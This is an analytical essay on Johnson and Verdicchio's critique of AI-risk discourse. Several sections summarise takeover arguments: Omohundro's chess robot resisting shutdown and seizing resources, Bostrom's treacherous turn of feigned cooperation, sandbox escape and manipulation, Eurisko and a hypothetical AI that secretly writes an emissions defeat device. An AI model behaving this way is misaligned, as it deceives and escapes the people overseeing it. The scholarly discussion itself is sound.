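# Sociotechnical blindness: Johnson and Verdicchio's critique of how AI risk is discussed

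## The fears about AI that the paper answered, 2014–2016

Sociotechnical blindness is the failure to see the people who create, deploy and maintain an AI system, and the decisions they make that shape it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio coined the term. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they attributed public fear of uncontrollable AI to two errors, this blindness and the belief that machines have the kind of autonomy that people have.

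In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far outstrip human intelligence. The press covered it under headlines such as Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. The introduction to that interview also cited Elon Musk's worries. *AI Anxiety*, a shorter companion paper by Johnson and Verdicchio, also listed Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among those worried.

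Johnson and Verdicchio's main targets were researchers rather than celebrities. *Reframing AI Discourse* criticises two chapters from a 2016 collection, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the other by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *AI Anxiety* criticises Bostrom. When these three write "AI" or "system", they usually mean only the program or robot, which Johnson and Verdicchio call the computational artefact.

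### Why a chess robot would resist the plug

Omohundro's argument begins with designers. In 2013 he posted long excerpts from the chapter on his website. In these posts, which include *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013), he asks the reader to imagine designing the control software for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, but the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost.

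Economists describe such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. A machine that chooses consistently then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In Omohundro's formal version the machine receives an input S and takes an action A at each of N steps, and at step t it picks the action that maximises

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N),

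where U is the utility of a whole history of inputs, P is the probability of that history given the actions, and the sum runs over every way the future inputs could turn out. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a real machine can only approximate it. Omohundro holds that a sufficiently powerful approximation still produces the behaviour he worries about.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many chess games as possible against good players. He reasons roughly that a future in which someone has unplugged the robot scores very low because it contains no more wins, so any action that makes unplugging less likely scores higher. If the robot's model of the world predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist scores higher still, because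 the function counts only chess wins and has no penalty for murder.

The same reasoning applies to resources. More computing power improves the robot's chess, and money buys chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks can serve its goal. Protecting its utility function can too, because if the function were changed so that the robot also had to play checkers, it would play less chess, which is a loss under the present function.

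Staying on and getting money are instrumental goals here, worth pursuing only because they help with something else. Omohundro calls them "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he notes that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. He also extends the drives to companies, committees and bacteria.

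That last extension bears on whether the argument assumes human psychology, since bacteria do not dread death. The argument requires a machine that ranks actions by their long-run results, a model of the world that includes the plug and the roboticist, an available action that affects them, and no term in the utility function that counts against harm. It does not require fear or hatred. But Omohundro asks readers to take "the chess robot's point of view" and compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath", which encourages them to imagine a frightened or vengeful machine.

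The argument is weaker in the middle of the list. An ordinary chess program models a board and can only move pieces. Omohundro assumes a robot that can model people and act against them, but he does not explain in the chess passage who gave it those abilities. Johnson and Verdicchio criticized this omission.

### Orders carried out to the letter

Yampolskiy's example concerns a different failure, in which people state a goal badly. Most of his paper deals with machines that tamper with their own reward, and he had a real case of this. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules. Some mornings Lenat found that it had shut itself off. Overnight it had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

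In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy supposes that scientists build a superintelligent machine and order it to "make all people happy". A human listener easily understands that this means health, wealth, loving relationships, and so on. A machine without human common sense has only the literal order, and it looks for the way to carry it out that is fastest or uses the fewest resources. Killing everyone would satisfy the order, since no unhappy people would remain. Forced lobotomies, surgery to fix a smile on every face, or a daily cocktail of drugs might also work.

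The order leads to catastrophe because the machine searches a very large set of options and judges them by a description that leaves out most of what the speaker cared about. Yampolskiy sorts imaginary wish-granters into literal, evil and benevolent ones, and this example needs only the literal kind. The machine doesn't need feelings either, and Yampolskiy writes that he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. But the scenario does assume a machine that is extremely good at finding ways to carry out an order and very bad at understanding what people mean by their words, and a reader may fairly ask why those two traits would go together.

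*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, describes a similar case in which the problem appears only later. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only in the intended way, by answering questions helpfully and making money. Its performance improves as it grows more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Its goal has not changed, and its good behaviour in the early stages gave no evidence of how it would behave later.

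### From a goal to a takeover

In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom described the danger as an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction and of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He argued that most final goals would lead to such a catastrophe if the machine pursuing them were capable enough. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips has a reason to remove people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could use the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom thought the danger came from sub-goals like this one, and he did not regard the final goals as evil in themselves.

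Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out the takeover scenario in four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. In covert preparation, the AI forms a long-term plan, feigns good behaviour and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
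4. In overt implementation, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Much of the argument depends on the second phase, in which the AI is supposed to gain "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, hacking, social manipulation and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

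Bostrom calls the change from cooperation to attack the treacherous turn. It can result from strategy. A weak machine that resists gets shut down, so a machine with long-range goals does better by cooperating until resistance would succeed. As with the chess robot, the reasoning depends on predicted consequences and requires no resentment. The machine wouldn't need a robot body either. Bostrom had already partly answered the question of how it could act without one when he told Oxford University Press that a superintelligence with no direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into doing its bidding, or into giving it access to the means to build its own infrastructure.

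In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio describe Bostrom's AI as acquiring new goals without direction from its designers. This is accurate for instrumental goals, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the machine abandons its original purpose. In the paperclip and sponsor cases, the disaster comes from pursuing that purpose too well.

Early readers had other doubts. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Miles Brundage reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). A later instalment of the reading group, *Superintelligence 28*, records his remark that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for how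 hard it is to make an AI more intelligent. If each improvement is hard to get, the second phase slows down and people have time to react. Both objections seem to merit more attention than whether the machine has human motives, because the scenario requires speed and power but not those motives.

### Developers, armies and markets

Johnson and Verdicchio charge this literature with leaving people out. The texts do not bear that out in its simplest form.

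Omohundro opens his abstract by claiming that military and economic pressures are driving the development of autonomous systems. He points to high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter and human involvement is a handicap. He also cites a 2010 Air Force report predicting that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems. He expects businesses to copy profitable software agents because copies are cheaper than staff, and he writes of "arms races toward autonomy". *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014) presents the same material as slides, starting with economic pressure and arms races and then listing recent investments, including Google's $500 million for the AI company DeepMind.

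His remedies also involve people. He wants engineers to prove mathematically that early systems will run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down under specified conditions. The engineers would then use those systems to help build more powerful ones. He wants laws and enforcement for machines, like those that restrain human sociopaths. He also lists ordinary software disasters, including one at a cancer institute in Panama, where miscalculated radiation doses killed at least eight patients and prosecutors indicted the physicians for murder.

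Bostrom's story involves even more people. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* sets the treacherous turn in a world of growing industries with vested interests, scientists with careers at stake, and governments that see AI as key to competitiveness and military security. Researchers test the seed AI in a sandbox, a closed environment. Because the results look good and past alarms have proved false, they let it out. People make the fatal decision, after their institutions draw the wrong lesson from a good safety record.

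He, too, discussed coordination. He told Oxford University Press that the world's technology had developed without much global coordination, and he compared humanity to a school bus full of quarrelling children with nobody in the driver's seat. *Superintelligence 28* summarises his book as favouring early international collaboration and a "common good principle", by which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

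Yampolskiy says less about the people involved. The scientists in his example give an order and are not mentioned again. He does consider whether law and social pressure could keep machines from tampering with their own rewards, but he doubts that external rules would work particularly well.

A narrower version of the charge is still defensible. The people in these texts mostly follow their incentives. Bostrom calls the outcome of the safety debate in his story "preordained", and in the interview he dismissed the question of whether to stop building AI as idle because there was no prospect of anyone doing so. Once the machine is strong, people appear as obstacles or dupes, and there is hardly any discussion of who keeps the power stations running. A critic who thinks funders and engineers have real choices at every stage could reasonably object to that without claiming that Bostrom and Omohundro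 overlooked them entirely.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published two open letters in 2015 that are easy to confuse. In one, on research priorities, it asked AI researchers to work on maximising AI's benefit to society as well as making it more capable. Johnson and Verdicchio cite this letter as a prominent example of concern about the future of AI, although it is mild as they describe it.

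The other letter opposed autonomous weapons. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), its signatories said the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one, and they thought a race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. They worried about what governments would do. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio approve of this letter because it directs concern at the people who might get hold of the weapons. Oddly, in *AI Anxiety* they cite the same letter for the claim that Gates, Musk and Hawking fear AI getting out of control.

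### Sociotechnical systems, and the two authors

Johnson and Verdicchio counter these scenarios with an idea from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Wiebe Bijker, a sociologist of technology, wrote of "sociotechnical ensembles", combinations of artefacts with human behaviour, social arrangements and meanings. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher, described how designers delegate to objects tasks that people would otherwise have to do.

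Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate both with the heating of a building. The furnace and the thermostat do different jobs, and people decide where the controls go, manufacture and install them, and set the temperature. Office staff may be unable to control the heating in their own rooms, but then a maintenance worker controls it, or a program whose parameters a person has chosen. If a description covers only the thermostat, the thermostat seems to heat the building by itself.

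David Mindell, a historian of technology and engineer, had made a related argument about robots in *Our Robots, Ourselves: Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy* (2015). He looked at machines in the deep sea and in space, where distance and danger give engineers strong reasons to do without people, and found that the machines were still closely tied to the people who worked with them. Mindell wrote about existing technology, and Johnson and Verdicchio wanted to apply the same approach to discussions of machines that nobody had built.

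Johnson and Verdicchio both came to the debate about AI risk from computing as well as philosophy. Johnson wrote *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first significant textbook in that field, and taught for many years at the University of Virginia. Verdicchio worked in a department of management and engineering at the University of Bergamo.

Johnson had already argued much of the underlying point in 2008, in "Un-making Artificial Moral Agents", a paper with the computer scientist Keith Miller. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed that a computer can count as a moral agent when described at a suitable level of abstraction, meaning with the right choice of which features to consider and which to ignore. Johnson and Miller replied that choosing a level of abstraction does not settle whether a computer is a moral agent, and that some choices are dangerous because they hide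 the people behind the computer. They concluded that descriptions of computers should keep them tethered to the humans who create and deploy them when agency and responsibility are in question.

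## The argument of 2017

*Reframing AI Discourse* appeared online in January 2017. Johnson and Verdicchio presented it as being about AI researchers' duty to describe their work responsibly to people outside the field. They feared that public alarm about uncontrollable machines would impede research. They held researchers partly responsible for the alarm, because researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation and outsiders take the word literally.

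### Artefacts and AI systems

The paper begins by distinguishing computational artefacts from AI systems, both of which people call AI. A computational artefact may be a plain program, which takes in and puts out digital data. It may also have sensors, as a thermostat does, that take in information from the non-digital world. If it also has actuators, such as wheels or arms, that act on that world, people usually call it a robot. Johnson and Verdicchio use "AI system" to mean any of these artefacts together with the people who launch it, monitor it and use its output, and the institutions that give its output a meaning.

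Johnson and Verdicchio ask the reader to imagine a superbly designed program for a new form of money, something like bitcoin or airline miles. The program has no use until people connect it to other computers, and it does not become money until many people accept that its records have value. Their other example is a military drone that selects targets and fires by itself. People still decide when and in what conditions to launch it, and its strike counts as an act of war because governments interpret such strikes that way.

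### Autonomy without a will

Running without human help is not enough to make an artefact autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step when writing the code. Johnson and Verdicchio contrast it with a software agent that buys shares in the best company on the market. The programmer writes the criteria for "best", but the purchase depends on data that arrive while the agent runs.

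When two companies tie, one version of the agent messages its user and waits for a decision. Another version breaks the tie by a rule in its code, perhaps by choosing the older company, the first in alphabetical order, or one at random. The second version is more autonomous.

On this account, computational autonomy is a matter of degree. An artefact has more of it when its actions depend more on conditions at run time and less on human intervention. A garden sprinkler on a timer has little, since its owners must switch it off after rain and turn it on in a heatwave. Adding a humidity sensor relieves them of both jobs. If the machine also had arms and wheels, it could travel round all the gardens in the area, fetching water or turning on taps where the soil is dry. Johnson and Verdicchio count this wider scope of action as a further gain in autonomy, although the machine has no desires at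 any stage.

### How far a machine can surprise its owner

Owners tend to stop watching an autonomous machine, which makes it harder to predict. If the watering robot is missing from its garden, they can guess that it is in someone else's, but not whose. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute such surprises to missing information. Anyone who knew the whole market and the purchasing agent's criteria could predict what it would buy. Predicting an ordinary random number generator requires knowing its formula and the exact time it started, and even the designer usually lacks this information. Nobody can predict the output of generators that send photons at a half-mirror and record which way each one goes.

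They then describe two limits on this unpredictability. Designers choose what kinds of input the machine can receive, and its actuators and programmed operations restrict how it can respond. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot predict its path across the floor but can be confident that it will not fly or climb the walls. It will also never compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation for doing so.

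They argue that learning does not remove these limits. Microsoft once released a Twitter chatbot that picked up racial slurs from users and repeated them until the company took it offline. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that only the content of the tweets was unpredictable, and that the bot did not learn to do anything new, such as log in to a bank. They add that better testing or closer observation might have prevented the slurs.

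This example also weakens the argument, because the bot did all its harm within its limits. Restricting a machine to one kind of output still allows the worst output of that kind, so the protection depends on how harmful that output can be. The worst a vacuum cleaner can do is fairly mild, but software that can send any message or run any command can do much more harm. Under Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, a machine with a wider scope of action is more autonomous, so the limits they describe are least reassuring for the most autonomous machines.

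### The slide to human autonomy

When applied to people, "autonomy" means the capacity to decide, choose and act. Johnson and Verdicchio connect it with freedom and, following Immanuel Kant, with morality. Leaves turn towards the sun according to the laws of nature, whereas a person who keeps a promise acts on a conception of law. Only beings that can act on such a conception can be expected to obey rules. Johnson and Verdicchio think that non-experts who hear of autonomous machines imagine something with free will and interests of its own, and infer that programming will not be enough to control it. They cite no surveys or interviews as evidence for this.

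Johnson and Verdicchio find the same problem in Omohundro, who writes of a robot's "drive" for self-protection. They accept such words as metaphors. But they argue that self-protection in a real robot would be computation that came from human instructions, and they criticize Omohundro for leaving this out.

*AI Anxiety* considers an obvious objection from computationalism, the view that human mental processes are computations, so a computer could in principle reproduce them, including autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that nobody has proved or entirely refuted this view, and that in either case people would have to decide to treat a configuration in a machine as equivalent to human autonomy. The need for such a decision seems right when the question is whether a machine deserves blame or respect, but it has little bearing on danger, since a robot that blocks access to its plug does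 so whatever people call the behaviour.

### The decisions between here and there

The paper's second charge is sociotechnical blindness. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that this blindness allows researchers to believe that AI systems became what they are without human intervention, and that it hides the "myriad of decisions" that separate present AI from any futuristic kind. People will have to decide which research to fund, what parameters to write into programs and what hardware to connect to them. They will also have to decide where to use the resulting artefacts, and who will launch, monitor and maintain them.

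In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate the blindness by contrasting a trading program with a stock exchange. The program is lines of code, while the exchange exists because people install such programs in it and recognise what the programs do as trading. They compare Bostrom's future to a global exchange where the programs keep trading after everyone has lost interest in making money and there are no companies behind the shares.

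The comparison shows that an exchange cannot survive without people. It doesn't rule out a bot doing damage while people are still there, and Bostrom's machine waits among people until it is strong enough to attack. Shares are also an unusually favourable example for the argument because, like airline miles, they have value only as long as people believe in them. A power station still needs people to maintain it, but it can run whether or not they believe in it.

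In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio also attribute the fear to a mistaken picture of technological development. They argue that futurists jump to the endpoint without considering the steps that lead there. Those steps would involve large technical leaps and many choices by designers and users, so no future is inevitable "simply from the nature of computation". Johnson and Verdicchio concede that human decisions will become more distant from what the machines do as the machines develop, but insist only that people will have taken part at some point.

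This is a good argument against inevitability, and it counts against Bostrom, who called the outcome of his imagined safety debate preordained. It is a weaker argument against risk, because many human decisions can add up to an outcome nobody wanted, as they do in a traffic jam.

### Who armed the chess robot?

Johnson and Verdicchio bring the two charges together in their treatment of Omohundro's chess robot, which kills to avoid being unplugged. Their reply runs roughly as follows:

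1. A machine can act only through the sensors, actuators and instructions it has.
2. Playing chess takes moves on a chessboard. Killing a person takes sensors that detect human bodies, actuators that can injure them, and software that controls those actuators.
3. If a chess robot has this equipment, somebody must have put it there.
4. The robot's goal came from a programmer or from another machine, which in turn had a maker, and the chain always leads back to a human designer's choice.
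5. Releasing a robot that is able to harm people is a human act, and the people who do it are responsible for the consequences.

Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the robot would have a gun attached to its body, or an arm that could use a knife. In *AI Anxiety*, they phrase the question as "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

This argument is decisive for a chess program that runs on a laptop, but less so for a robot that plays on a physical board, which might well have a camera to see the pieces and an arm to lift them. Such a robot would mainly lack the software for violence. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the instruction to pull a trigger must be in the robot's memory, and that it gets there through a programmer or "indirectly by means of machine learning". Supposing that a machine could act without any such instruction would mean believing in magic.

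Omohundro does not suppose this. He worries that a machine which searches for high-scoring actions will arrive at harmful ones that its designer never wrote, and the word "indirectly" allows for that. The 2017 paper itself describes a harmless case of such a search. Google's engineers trained robotic arms to open doors by giving them roughly suitable commands. At every attempt the software added small random values to the parameters for the arm's position. The system stored the movements that worked best, which nobody had written, though the engineers had chosen the task.

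The argument about the goal has a similar gap. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the designer knows that the robot will play chess even if that means killing someone. If so, they say, it was irresponsible to build the robot with dangerous equipment and let it loose. They do not consider a designer who doesn't know, which is the case Omohundro describes, where the goal looked harmless. Omohundro predicts in his abstract that autonomous systems will behave harmfully "unless they are very carefully designed", and in discussing the chess robot he calls on designers to build in cooperative goals. Both sides hold designers responsible, but they disagree about how easily a conscientious designer could go wrong.

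### The galloping robot dog

Johnson and Verdicchio use the same method of tracing things back against a more cautious opponent, Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual connection between responsibility and control. People can justly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and can choose otherwise. An operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways nobody specified. Neither party then has enough control, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

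One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy and pet. He imagines an advanced version that experiments with its walk, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents, or nobody, because the development was unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio report that he judged it unforeseeable, but he only raises this as the last in a series of questions. He does later assert that such gaps in responsibility exist.

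Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the robot dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They say Matthias has hidden the human actions and omissions that made the dog dangerous.

This is convincing for the dog. A designer can foresee that a machine moving around a home might hit a child without foreseeing that it will gallop. But Matthias also describes a Mars rover that falls into a hole even though it has obstacle avoidance. The rover films the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by comparing new ground with ground it has already crossed. Matthias argues that a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors in order to learn. An extra goal may prevent one kind of accident without eliminating errors in general.

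Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that such errors never leave a gap in responsibility. Sometimes a bad outcome is an accident and nobody deserves blame. In other cases people are indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for having got into the car. The engineers of a driverless car, for example, may have been negligent.

They also argue that the idea of a gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and nobody can have a reason to do what is impossible. This argument works better against their definition than against Matthias, who says only that it would be unjust to blame people who lacked control.

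*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "deflationism" for replies that dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem, and Johnson and Verdicchio's reply fits that description. The paper rejects such replies as unsatisfactory, along with the opposite view that the problem is new and intractable.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The child injured by the robot dog would therefore probably have a claim, unless the manufacturer could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge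 of the time. This liability does not depend on fault, so a court could order the manufacturer to pay without deciding whether anyone was to blame or in control.

### Responsible for it, but in control of it?

Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that public fear is misdirected because the behaviour of artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them". Tracing a goal or a knife back to a designer does not establish such control. Someone who lights a fire on a dry hillside is responsible for the damage but may be unable to stop the fire.

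Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separate the two with the concept of a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. A machine with a control gap exposes people to morally unacceptable risks, and its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap. On this view, the machines could still be dangerous even if Johnson and Verdicchio were right about who is to blame in every case.

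Johnson and Verdicchio are also unclear about how likely the feared machines are. They write that Omohundro's robot would need radically new forms of computation, whose possibility is "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown". Later they describe the imagined machines as impossible with the computing available today "and for the foreseeable future". The two statements are consistent only if someone can foresee that no new kind of computing will arrive, which no one can do if its possibility is unknown.

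It is also doubtful that the scenarios need a new kind of computing. Johnson and Verdicchio say, in discussing Yampolskiy's happiness machine, that a radical breakthrough must occur before a machine's choices could be comparable to human freedom of action. But Yampolskiy's machine only has to find a way to carry out an order, and Omohundro's only has to rank actions by their expected score. If neither machine needs human freedom, the lack of it in today's computers does not rule out the scenarios.

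The end of *AI Anxiety* is more guarded. Johnson and Verdicchio adapt the advice to "follow the money" and recommend that people worried about AI "follow the humans", meaning the investors, the designers, and those who decide when a system has been tested enough. They add that people's interests differ and that AI will probably serve some at the expense of others.

They also grant that people may adopt AI without setting adequate bounds on it, and that such AI "can go out of human control". They call this possibility "already quite real" for certain existing systems, which they do not name. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that designers control what artefacts do, unless control means only that the designers could have built something else. In that case, Johnson and Verdicchio would disagree with Bostrom much more about whom to watch than about whether a machine can escape control.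 They even describe how a machine could do so without resisting. People might still be able to switch it off, but the more they had come to depend on it, the more they would lose by doing so.

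## How the authors and others used the idea after 2017

The 2017 argument left open how much of an outcome to attribute to a machine and how much to the people around it. Johnson and Verdicchio took up that problem in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018) by examining a real fraud that depended on software. They did not use the term "sociotechnical blindness" there, but they were again trying to keep attention on the people involved.

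### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", in this case software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. During a test, the software adjusted the catalytic converters and valves to reduce emissions. In ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

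Top managers had asked for a car that met both the EPA's standards and performance targets. According to the managers, the engineers realised that the engines could not do this without significant investment, did not want to give their superiors bad news, and added the device on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the managers had still set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

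Johnson and Verdicchio start with two familiar kinds of agency. An alarm clock that goes off when it is time to leave has causal agency, because it makes something happen. A person who tells a friend that it is time to leave also has intentional agency, because the person acts on an intention. The defeat device had only causal agency, but it made the fraud possible and helped to shape what the engineers intended. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore attribute the fraud to "triadic agency", the combined agency of a user who wants a goal achieved, a designer who creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact itself. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, so the users in this case were the managers, not the drivers.

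On this account, all three produced the fraud, but only the people are responsible for it, because society holds people responsible in order to influence how they behave. Responsibility should therefore fall on those who can make bad outcomes less likely.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine a version of the case in which Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, and the EPA later finds that it has written a defeat device. Since the AI has no intentions, it cannot be malicious or negligent, so an investigator has to ask how Volkswagen came to have such a machine. The managers may have ordered one that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal, or the software engineers may never have asked whether it would have to obey the law. In the most extreme version, a superintelligence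 sets the goal, designs the solution and carries it out.

| Case | User | Designer | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 fraud | Managers | Engineers | Defeat device |
| An AI replaces the engineers | Managers | The AI | Defeat device |
| How Volkswagen got that AI | Managers | Software engineers | Tools for building the AI |
| A superintelligence does everything | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |

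In the last case, the investigator goes back through earlier triads until one includes people. Those people may have been negligent in handing over goals without setting adequate limits.

By imagining this AI, Johnson and Verdicchio concede more to the other side than they did in the 2017 paper. They had asked who put the knife in the chess robot's hand, but nobody at the imagined Volkswagen writes a defeat device or asks for one. The AI finds a harmful way to carry out an order, much as Yampolskiy's happiness machine does. Johnson and Verdicchio are interested in who should answer for this afterwards. Knowing that would help a court, but it offers little to a manager who wants to prevent the fraud, beyond the advice to set limits.

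Their reason for exempting the AI is also weaker than it looks. If responsibility belongs to whoever can make harm less likely, an AI that could check its designs against the Clean Air Act seems to be responsible too. They exclude it on a separate criterion, that it lacks intentions, but they admit they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, which would allow a program to have intentions. Their stronger argument is that blaming the AI would "do no good", since it would give the managers an excuse.

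The practical view of responsibility also gives Johnson and Verdicchio a new answer to Matthias, who thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. People who expect to be blamed have a reason to be careful beforehand. Johnson and Verdicchio do not settle whether such blame is fair.

### Whether code can contain values

Johnson and Verdicchio next turned from blame to ethics in *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023), a three-page column in *Communications of the ACM*. They questioned the idea that adding ethics to AI produces "ethical AI". They argued that two things must be alike in kind to be added together, and they doubted that ethics is computational. They also considered whether social conventions and practices might connect ethics and AI.

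Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, developed this into a full argument that nobody can embed values in a computational artefact. They also returned to the term "sociotechnical blindness", using it to mean neglecting the relations between an artefact and the people who design it, prepare its data or make decisions based on its output. This is essentially the original meaning, with more emphasis on data and use.

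One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples comes from an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who studied how a social network distributed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. Fewer women than men saw it. The network auctions each chance to show a user an advertisement, and chooses the winner mainly by the size of the bid but also by how likely the user is to click. Companies selling consumer products bid heavily to reach young women, which makes advertising to them more expensive, and the algorithm was designed to keep costs down. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with what other advertisers would pay, and was not in the code itself.

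This explains well where the disparity came from, but not as well where to fix it. The network could presumably adjust the code so that every job advertisement reached equal numbers of men and women, without changing anyone's ideas about gender. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can solve some problems, but they insist that it must involve "much more than re-coding".

They also reuse Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that repeated racial slurs. In 2017 they used it to show that a learning machine stays within its programmed operations. Now they count the trolls who taught it the slurs as part of the system, so "Tay" was racist only if the name includes those people. Keeping its output acceptable would take up-to-date knowledge of a society's attitudes and control over who talked to it, as well as new code.

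The third example is Iron Dome, which its designers intended to defend Israeli lives. Hamas may find a tactic that defeats it, such as firing very large salvoes or missiles with flight times too short for interception. Israelis would then die even though the code had not changed. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether somebody would then have "disembedded" the value of defending lives. They are arguing against the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who holds that designers can embed values in AI. But van de Poel already distinguishes the values that designers embed from those that people realise in use, and a lock that a burglar has picked was still designed for security. A better objection to his view is that different groups attribute conflicting values to the same system. Some people see Iron Dome as protection, and others see it as a tool of hegemony.

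Kudina and van de Poel (2024) themselves argue that designers should consider how AI will work in the wider sociotechnical systems it joins, so the disagreement is narrower than the language of embedding suggests.

Johnson and Verdicchio also broadened the range of people they considered. The only people in the Volkswagen triad were those who commissioned and designed the software, so it left out anyone who breathed the fumes. In 2024 they warned that concentrating on users can lead analysts to neglect everyone else an artefact affects, including the women who never saw the job advertisement. But they did not revise the definition of sociotechnical blindness to cover those people.

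### Policy documents and headlines

Other writers had begun to use the 2017 paper before its authors extended it to values. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues cite it to support changing how experts talk about AI. In 2019, to find out whether researchers and policymakers mean the same thing by "AI", they surveyed two groups of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and analysed 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. They sorted definitions by whether each compared machines with humans or with an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal as well as possible.

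In the second survey, 65% of the researchers preferred an example definition of the ideal kind. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions emphasised human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The results fit Johnson and Verdicchio's worry that people outside the field think of AI in human terms, but they do not show that researchers' language is the cause, since most of the researchers preferred definitions that did not compare AI with humans.

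Krafft and colleagues also associate existential risk with human-like AI. In their first survey, 42% of researchers agreed that existential threats were relevant to AI, compared with 82% for economic inequality and 83% for oppression and discrimination. Krafft and colleagues fear that human-like definitions draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from those already in use. But Omohundro's chess robot maximises expected utility, so it fits the ideal kind of definition. A policymaker who adopted the researchers' preferred wording would still have to deal with Omohundro's argument.

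Krafft and colleagues recommend the definition used by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. They like its reference to "human-defined objectives", and cite the 2017 paper again for the point that an AI's goals are human goals. But the same definition says that AI systems have "varying levels of autonomy", and Johnson and Verdicchio blamed the word "autonomy" for the confusion. Krafft and colleagues use Johnson and Verdicchio's argument, but the term "sociotechnical blindness" does not appear in their main text.

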